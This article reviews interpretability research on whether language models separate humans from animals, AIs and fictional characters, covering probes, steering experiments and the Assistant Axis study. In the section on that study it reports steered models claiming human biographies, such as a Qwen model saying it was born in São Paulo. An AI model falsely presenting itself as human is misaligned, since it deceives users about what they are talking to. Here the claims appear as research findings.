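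Researchers could test this without using the word "animal". They could tell a model that dogs, horses and bats have an invented enzyme, then measure the probability it gives to chimpanzees, teachers and robins having it too. Teachers are biologically closer to dogs than robins are, so a higher probability for robins than for teachers would suggest that the model separates people from other animals even in a biological context. A moral version would replace the enzyme with a rule, for example that it is wrong to confine dogs, horses and bats in a small space. The model might give the rule a higher probability for teachers than for robins because people already have stronger protection. To correct for this, researchers would also have to measure the probability for teachers without mentioning the other animals, and count only the difference between the two results.

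## Do models keep humans apart from AIs and from fictional beings?

WordNet classes people and animals as two kinds of organism. It places robots, angels and Sherlock Holmes far from both, although in ordinary text they talk, want things and have names, much as people do. A model that learns from such text could learn WordNet's groupings or different ones.

### Artificial and imaginary beings in WordNet

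Two websites, ConceptNet and HyperDic, reproduce the relevant parts of WordNet. The machines in the table come from ConceptNet's entry for *automaton*, and the upper levels come from its entries for *imaginary being* and *spiritual being*. Sherlock Holmes comes from HyperDic's entry for *fictional character*, and the elf also comes from HyperDic.

| Being | Entries above it |
|---|---|
| robot | mechanism |
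| android | robot, mechanism |
| hobbit | imaginary being, imagination |
| Sherlock Holmes | fictional character, imaginary being, imagination |
| angel | spiritual being, belief |
| elf | fairy, spiritual being, belief |

The hierarchy therefore classes a robot as a device, Holmes as a product of the imagination and an angel as a belief. The shortest path from "robot" to "person" has eight links. "Fictional character" is even further from "person", because the path goes through "entity", the entry above all other nouns.

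WordNet's editors also sorted nouns into broad files by subject, and put imaginary and spiritual beings in the same file as people. The entry for "fictional character" defines it as "an imaginary person", but HyperDic lists Snoopy, a beagle, and Babar, an elephant, alongside Hamlet. The entry therefore groups fictional characters together whether they are people or animals.

A few words belong to more than one of these categories. HyperDic lists two senses of *golem*, one as a synonym of "robot" and another as an artificially created human being in Jewish folklore. ConceptNet gives "automaton" a second sense under "person". Taxonomies also differ in how they classify fictional beings. ConceptNet lists "biped", "fictional thing" and "sentient animal" as broader terms for *elf*, in addition to WordNet's "fairy".

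WordNet has no entry for an AI that someone could talk to. HyperDic's entry for *ai* lists a branch of computer science, a US Army agency, artificial insemination and the three-toed sloth. Park and colleagues' rule requires only one matching sense, so "ai" would count as an animal because of the sloth. A study that takes its categories from WordNet therefore can't show how close together a model places humans and AIs.

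### Three questions about AIs

"Does the model distinguish humans from AIs?" could mean three things: whether the word "AI" lies closer to "human" or to "machine", whether the model's hidden states differ between talking to a human and talking to another AI, or whether the model represents the character it speaks as, usually an AI assistant, as different from a human character. A model could be good at telling human conversation partners from AI ones and still describe itself as a person.

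No one seems to have published a measurement of how models represent the word "AI" relative to "human", "animal" and "machine". The result would be as hard to interpret as it is for "human", because "AI" can refer to a field of research, a product label or a character in a film. Researchers have more directly studied how models represent their conversation partners and their own character.

### Does the model represent whom it is talking to?

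The slides *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, by Rachel Metzgar, a doctoral candidate in psychology at Princeton, present experiments on whether language models distinguish humans from AIs. Metzgar had copies of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, a 2023 Meta model, talk to each other in 2,000 five-turn conversations covering 40 topics. Metzgar told one copy in its instructions that its partner was either a human called Gregory or Rebecca, or an AI called ChatGPT or GPT-4, but the partner was always another copy of the same model.

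In the control, the instruction gave the model a code word for the session, either "a human" or "an AI", and no information about the partner. This tested whether the words alone could cause a difference.

The partner's label affected 17 of 23 measures of style and quality, while the code word affected none. The model asked more questions, used more fillers and referred more often to what people think or feel when its partner was labelled human, and was more polite and positive when its partner was labelled AI. Metzgar also had 23 people hold 40 spoken conversations each with partners labelled as human or AI, all of whom were AIs. Only four of the 23 measures differed, and not always in the same direction as for the model. On social topics, for example, people asked the supposed AI more questions. The smaller number of conversations makes differences harder to detect, but it doesn't explain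 why some were reversed.

Metzgar then trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the partner's label from the hidden state just before the model responds. She trained the probes on 80 per cent of the conversations and tested them on the other 400.

| | Partner's label | Code word |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer | 79.5% | 55.0% |
| Average over layers | 73.6% | 51.7% |
| Layers above chance | 41 of 41 | 0 of 41 |

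With 400 test conversations, a probe that guessed at random would score between 45 and 55 per cent about 95 times in 100. The best control score is therefore what we would expect chance to produce as the highest score across 41 layers, and 79.5 per cent is far above it.

The probe may still be detecting the partner's name rather than its type. The names always matched the labels, so the probe could have learned to distinguish "Gregory" from "ChatGPT" without using "a human" and "an AI". The control doesn't rule this out, because it repeated the labels but left out the names. A stricter test would include "Gregory (an AI)" and "ChatGPT (a human)", or train the probe on one pair of names and test it on another.

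The probe may also be detecting differences in the conversations themselves. By the time it reads the hidden state, the model has often been chatting casually with "Gregory" and politely with "ChatGPT", so the earlier turns already contain clues to the label. The control conversations contain no such clues, because the code word didn't change their style. The text does seem to contribute a little. The model has 40 layers but 41 sets of vectors, so the extra set must be the token embeddings, which contain no information about context. A probe can score above chance there only if the tokens it reads differ between the two conditions. The effect must be small, because accuracy in the first five sets was not significantly higher than in the control. Testing the probe before the model's first reply would remove the problem.

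### What happens when the partner's type is edited?

To test whether the model uses this information, Metzgar steered it while it answered 60 ordinary questions. She added the probes' weights to steer it toward a human partner and subtracted them to steer it toward an AI, in the 15 layers where the probes were most accurate. Steering changed 13 of 21 measures, mostly in the same direction as the labels had. One question was how to tell a neighbour to be quieter without being rude. Steered toward a human partner, the model wrote a chatty reply full of "right?" and "you know", with stage directions such as "smile" and "giggle". Steered toward an AI partner, it wrote a numbered list of tips, much like its normal answer.

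The direction clearly affects style, but it could represent a casual way of talking that the model uses with humans and others. Metzgar chose the strength of the edit partly by how many measures changed, which tends to inflate the count. She also doesn't report steering along the code-word probe or a random direction, so we can't tell how many of the 13 changes any strong edit would cause.

To test what the partner probe represents, she compared it with other directions. For each of ten mental topics, including attention, emotion and agency, she wrote 40 prompts about humans and 40 matching ones about AIs. In the agency prompts, for example, a human chooses to take a risk and an AI selects a high-variance strategy. The difference between the average hidden states for the two sets gave a direction for each topic. All ten directions aligned more closely with the probe than two controls did.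 One control contrasted round and angular shapes, and the other contrasted human cells that divide to heal a wound with AI subroutines that replicate to repair a module.

The biological control matters more, because its prompts also contain "human" and "AI". If the alignment came only from those words, the mental topics shouldn't have scored higher than the biological ones. A direction for formality aligned no better than the one for shapes, which is some evidence that the probe measures more than style. But the formality prompts describe formal and informal messages rather than being written in those styles, so they may not capture the difference between a chat and a list of tips. The prompts about human minds also mention desks, eyes and meetings, while those about AIs mention databases and queries, so some of the alignment could come from the difference between everyday and technical vocabulary.

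### Humans, animals, robots and God on the same scales

Another of Metzgar's experiments replaces the choice between human and AI with a wider range of beings. It uses a 2007 survey by the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, in which about 2,400 people compared 13 characters on 18 mental capacities. The answers formed two dimensions. Experience is the capacity to feel, for example pain or joy, and agency is the capacity to plan and act. This is the human average for six of the characters:

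| Character | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Adult woman | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Girl of five | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Chimpanzee | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Dog | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| God | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Robot | 0.13 | 0.22 |

People rate God close to an adult woman in agency but close to a robot in experience, so they don't arrange these beings along a single line from human to non-human.

Metzgar gave the same comparisons to a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Its answers also reduced to two main dimensions, but these dimensions didn't separate feeling from acting. One was unrelated to either human dimension. The other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with experience, which was statistically significant, and 0.50 with agency, which was not. A model could produce this result by ranking the characters roughly by their resemblance to a healthy adult. The comparison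 covers only 13 characters, so it is suggestive at most.

### What kind of character does the model speak as?

A base model can continue a text in the voice of almost anyone. Developers then train it further to respond as one character, a helpful assistant. Metzgar's slides cite a 2026 account of this by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, called the persona selection model. According to this account, the later training brings out one of the many characters the model has already learned to simulate.

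Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for these characters in the hidden states of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 human and non-human roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five instructions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Another model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. A response that played the role fully didn't mention being an AI. The researchers averaged the hidden states over the accepted responses to get a vector for each role.

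They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The leading direction was very similar in all three models. It ran from roles such as consultant, reviewer and evaluator at one end to roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan at the other. The vector for the default assistant, measured without a role, was almost at the consultant end of this direction and somewhere in the middle of the others.

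This direction doesn't separate humans from non-humans. Consultants and reviewers are at one end, while hermits, pilgrims and bohemians are at the other, alongside ghosts and whales. The next two directions don't separate them clearly either. In Qwen and Llama, the second comes closest, ranging from collective beings such as swarm and hive to individuals such as teenager and amateur. On the third, "robot" is grouped with hacker and spy in Qwen, and with mathematician and virus in Llama.

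A separate direction for being human could still exist. Principal components depend on which roles are on the list, and a direction can be consistent without accounting for much of the variation. A more direct method is to subtract the average vector for non-human roles from the average for human roles, then see where the default assistant falls between the two averages. Lu and colleagues don't report this comparison, though it could be made with their role vectors.

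### When does an assistant claim to be human?

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's vector minus the average vector of all fully played roles. To test its effect, they chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Without steering, the models typically took on these roles while still identifying as an AI. They then steered the models away from the assistant and asked questions such as "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?"

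In one example, Qwen played an economist. Without steering, it answered that it was a language model developed by Alibaba, but when steered away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. As a debugger, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience.

A judge model sorted the answers that no longer came from the assistant. It labelled them human if they mentioned lived experience or a human name, non-human if they used an invented name such as "AccountBot", and mystical if they were written in an esoteric style. The models responded differently:

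- Qwen was the most likely to claim to be human.
- Llama was the most likely to give up the assistant's identity, and divided about equally between human and non-human characters.
- Gemma rarely claimed to be human and preferred non-human characters.

Under very strong steering, Llama and Gemma both shifted to mystical, theatrical prose.

Steering along the axis evidently weakens the assistant's identity, and the model and the prompt determine what replaces it. If the axis were a direction for "AI rather than human", steering along it should have produced mostly human characters in all three models. "AccountBot" is presumably still software, so some of the non-human answers only replace one AI character with another. The roles in this test were also largely human professions, so a human biography is a natural continuation once the model no longer answers as an AI.

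Part of the effect follows from how Lu and colleagues built the axis. The responses counted as fully playing a role exclude any that mention being an AI, while the default responses have no such restriction. The difference between the two averages may therefore partly represent "identifies as an AI". That makes it less surprising that the models stop identifying as AIs when steered in the opposite direction, though it wouldn't make the result wrong.

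Lu and colleagues took the axis from the trained assistants and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and collected 400 continuations at each steering strength. Steering toward the assistant produced more speakers who were helpful human professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant draws mainly on helpful human characters in the training text and becomes associated with being an AI later.

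So the default assistant seems to share much of its representation with certain kinds of people, even though it normally states that it is an AI. But the role vectors may exaggerate the similarity. The vectors for partly played roles come from responses in which the model still identifies as an AI. Models tend to play roles like consultant this way, so some of the apparent closeness between assistant and consultant could come from comparing two sets of answers by the same AI character.

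The position on the axis also varies within a conversation. In simulated chats about coding and writing, the models stayed close to the default, but they moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position. A measurement of how a model represents itself is therefore valid only for the kind of conversation it was made in.

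### A peanut in love

Stories can give human qualities to things that don't normally have them. In *When Language Models Fall in Love*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023) tested whether models adapt to this. They gave GPT-2, Meta's OPT and the first LLaMA models, with up to 30 billion parameters, stories from earlier experiments on people. Those experiments had measured a brain response that increases when a word doesn't fit its context. For the models, Hanna and colleagues measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a word.

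In one story, a nurse talks to an oar that has been in a boating accident. At the first mention of the oar, the models give "oar" a much lower probability than they would give "sailor" in the same place. By the third mention, most of the difference is gone. People adapt too, and by the third mention their responses to the two words no longer differed detectably. Only the largest models matched people in this.

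Repetition could explain the drop, since a model can copy a word that has already appeared. Another set of 60 stories avoids this by testing a new word. In one, a diamond eats erasers, sings songs and sits next to a girl. The final sentence describes it as either "foolish" or "valuable". For every model, the adjective that fits the character, here "foolish", was less surprising on average, and for the larger models it was less surprising in over 90 per cent of the stories. Without the story, the other adjective was less surprising.

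A model could still succeed by ignoring the diamond and choosing a word that fits the rest of the story. Hanna and colleagues cite a simple model by other researchers that does something like this. They therefore tested sentences with just one clue, such as "The boat snored and started to", and compared the prediction for the next word with two references. The human reference is "The woman started to", and the inanimate one is "The boat started to". With A(w) for the probability of the word w after the human reference and O(w) for its probability after the sentence with the clue, the distance from the human reference is

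D(A, O) = Σ A(w) log [A(w) / O(w)], where the sum runs over all words.

Suppose only "walk" and "sink" could follow. Without the clue, if the probability of "walk" is 0.9 for the woman and 0.1 for the boat, the distance between the two is 1.76. If the clue "snored" raises the boat's probability of "walk" to 0.6, the distance falls to 0.23.

In 10,000 sentences, adding one verb consistently moved the models' predictions closer to those for a human. With the OPT models and, more weakly, LLaMA, the predictions ended up closer to those for a human than to those for the object. The effect varied greatly between sentences. "The kilt commented and started to" led to "walk" and "laugh", whereas "The telephone sighed and began to" led to "ring". Verbs for mental activity had a somewhat stronger effect than verbs for physical activity, perhaps because physical verbs such as "dance" are used metaphorically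 of objects more often than mental verbs such as "volunteer".

The references were all words for people, such as "woman" and "child", so this test measures how human the predictions become. It doesn't show whether the predictions for the kilt are now closer to those for a person than to those for a dog. Testing that would require a reference such as "The dog started to". For "snored", the dog might fit as well as the person, but "commented" should favour the person.

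The study measured only outputs, as Hanna and colleagues note, so it can't show what changes inside the model. The hidden state of "peanut" might move toward those of words for people, or it might stay where it is while other parts of the context determine the next word.

### Can hidden states separate the possible from the impossible?

Later work found related distinctions in hidden states, though for events and not for characters. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied four kinds of event, which they illustrate with ways of chilling a drink:

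- probable: using ice
- improbable: using snow
- impossible: using fire
- inconceivable: using yesterday

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) found in *Shades of Zero* that people distinguish the last two even though they consider both to have almost no chance of happening. Lepori and colleagues calculated their directions using sentences from that study. For each pair of categories, they took the hidden states at the full stops of paired sentences, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences.

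They then tested the directions on other data. The impossible sentences used to find the directions violated physical laws, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, while some test sentences violated biological laws, such as being born with two wings. The inconceivable sentences used to find the directions replaced a concrete noun with an abstract one, as in baking a cake inside a sigh. The test sentences included "The laptop bought the teacher", in which an inanimate thing acts as a person. In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions separated the categories at least as well as the probability of the whole sentence did, and sometimes much better.

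This is evidence that hidden states contain information about which things can act. Word choice alone can't explain it, because some pairs used the same words in a different order, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". But a contrast between a teacher and a laptop doesn't show that the same direction separates people from robots, which can also buy things in a story.

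The directions also predicted people's disagreements. Lepori and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that used an event's position along three of the directions to predict what share of people would call the event possible. They compared it with a version that used only the sentence's probability. The table shows some of their examples for Gemma 2 9B.

| Someone is about to ... | People who say "possible" | Predicted from directions | Predicted from probability |
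|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

These are selected examples, but the directions also did better across the full datasets. The evidence that models use the directions is weaker, since Lepori and colleagues describe their steering results as preliminary.

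Their sentences came without a story, so it is unclear how the two studies fit together. Researchers could measure where "The peanut was in love" falls along these directions, both alone and after a story about a romantic peanut. If the story moved the sentence toward "probable", the directions would represent what is normal in the current context. If the sentence's position stayed the same while the model's predictions adapted to the story, the hidden states would contain the facts about real peanuts alongside those of the story.

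### Being fictional is different from being impossible

A fictional person can do perfectly ordinary things, and a sentence about a real person can be impossible:

| | Real person | Fictional person |
|---|---|---|
| Possible event | Einstein played the violin. | Holmes played the violin. |
| Impossible event | Einstein walked through a wall. | Holmes walked through a wall. |

Lepori and colleagues' directions should separate the upper row from the lower one. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether any direction separates the two columns. The other studies don't measure this either. Lu and colleagues' roles are mostly types, such as bard and ghost, and Sakata and colleagues kept only people they could confirm in a database of facts. Li left "god" out of her animacy study because the word could refer to a human-like being or to something imaginary.

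If a model distinguishes fictional people from real ones, it could do so in several ways. It might represent Holmes as a person and add a mark for fiction, which Snoopy would share. It might instead have a category for fictional characters that is separate from both people and animals, as WordNet does. Or it might use unrelated marks for fictional people and fictional animals.

Researchers could use probes to tell these arrangements apart. They would train one probe to detect people and another to detect animals, using only real examples such as Marie Curie and Laika, the Soviet space dog. They would train a third to separate real from fictional people, then test whether it also separates real from fictional animals.

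| Arrangement | Person probe recognizes Holmes | Animal probe recognizes Snoopy | Fiction probe works on animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person or animal, plus a shared mark of fiction | yes | yes | yes |
| One separate category of fictional characters | no | no | yes |
| Person or animal, plus unrelated marks | yes | yes | no |

It seems most likely that models mark real people and fictional characters as human in the same way. Novels describe their characters with the same verbs, jobs and family relations that other texts use for real people, so a model that learns from co-occurrence should place Sherlock Holmes close to real detectives. Hanna and colleagues' results also fit this view. In their work, a few human actions were enough to make a model continue a sentence about a kilt as if the kilt were a person. But this is an inference from behaviour and word statistics, and Snoopy, a dog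 who writes novels, would be a harder case than Holmes.

A fiction probe trained on famous names could succeed just by detecting associated words, since text about Holmes often mentions Conan Doyle, films and actors. Invented names avoid this problem. A test could introduce Anna Weber, a doctor in Lyon, as a character in a novel in one text and as the subject of a newspaper article in another, then read the model's hidden state at a later mention of her name.

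Even then, the probe might detect only that the text is about a novel, and nothing about Anna. Ruling this out requires a text that includes both a real and a fictional person, for example "The novelist Anna Weber invented the doctor Clara Roth", followed by sentences that mention each of them again. A probe for the subject of the text would give similar readings for both women, whereas a probe for fictional people should pick out only Clara. Swapping the names in half of the texts would control for any effect of the names.

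Steering could then show whether the model uses the distinction. Subtracting the fiction direction from Clara's hidden states should make the model more likely to predict that Anna could meet her for lunch, without changing its predictions about her work as a doctor. If the model also stopped treating Clara as a doctor or a person, the direction would encode more than whether she is fictional.
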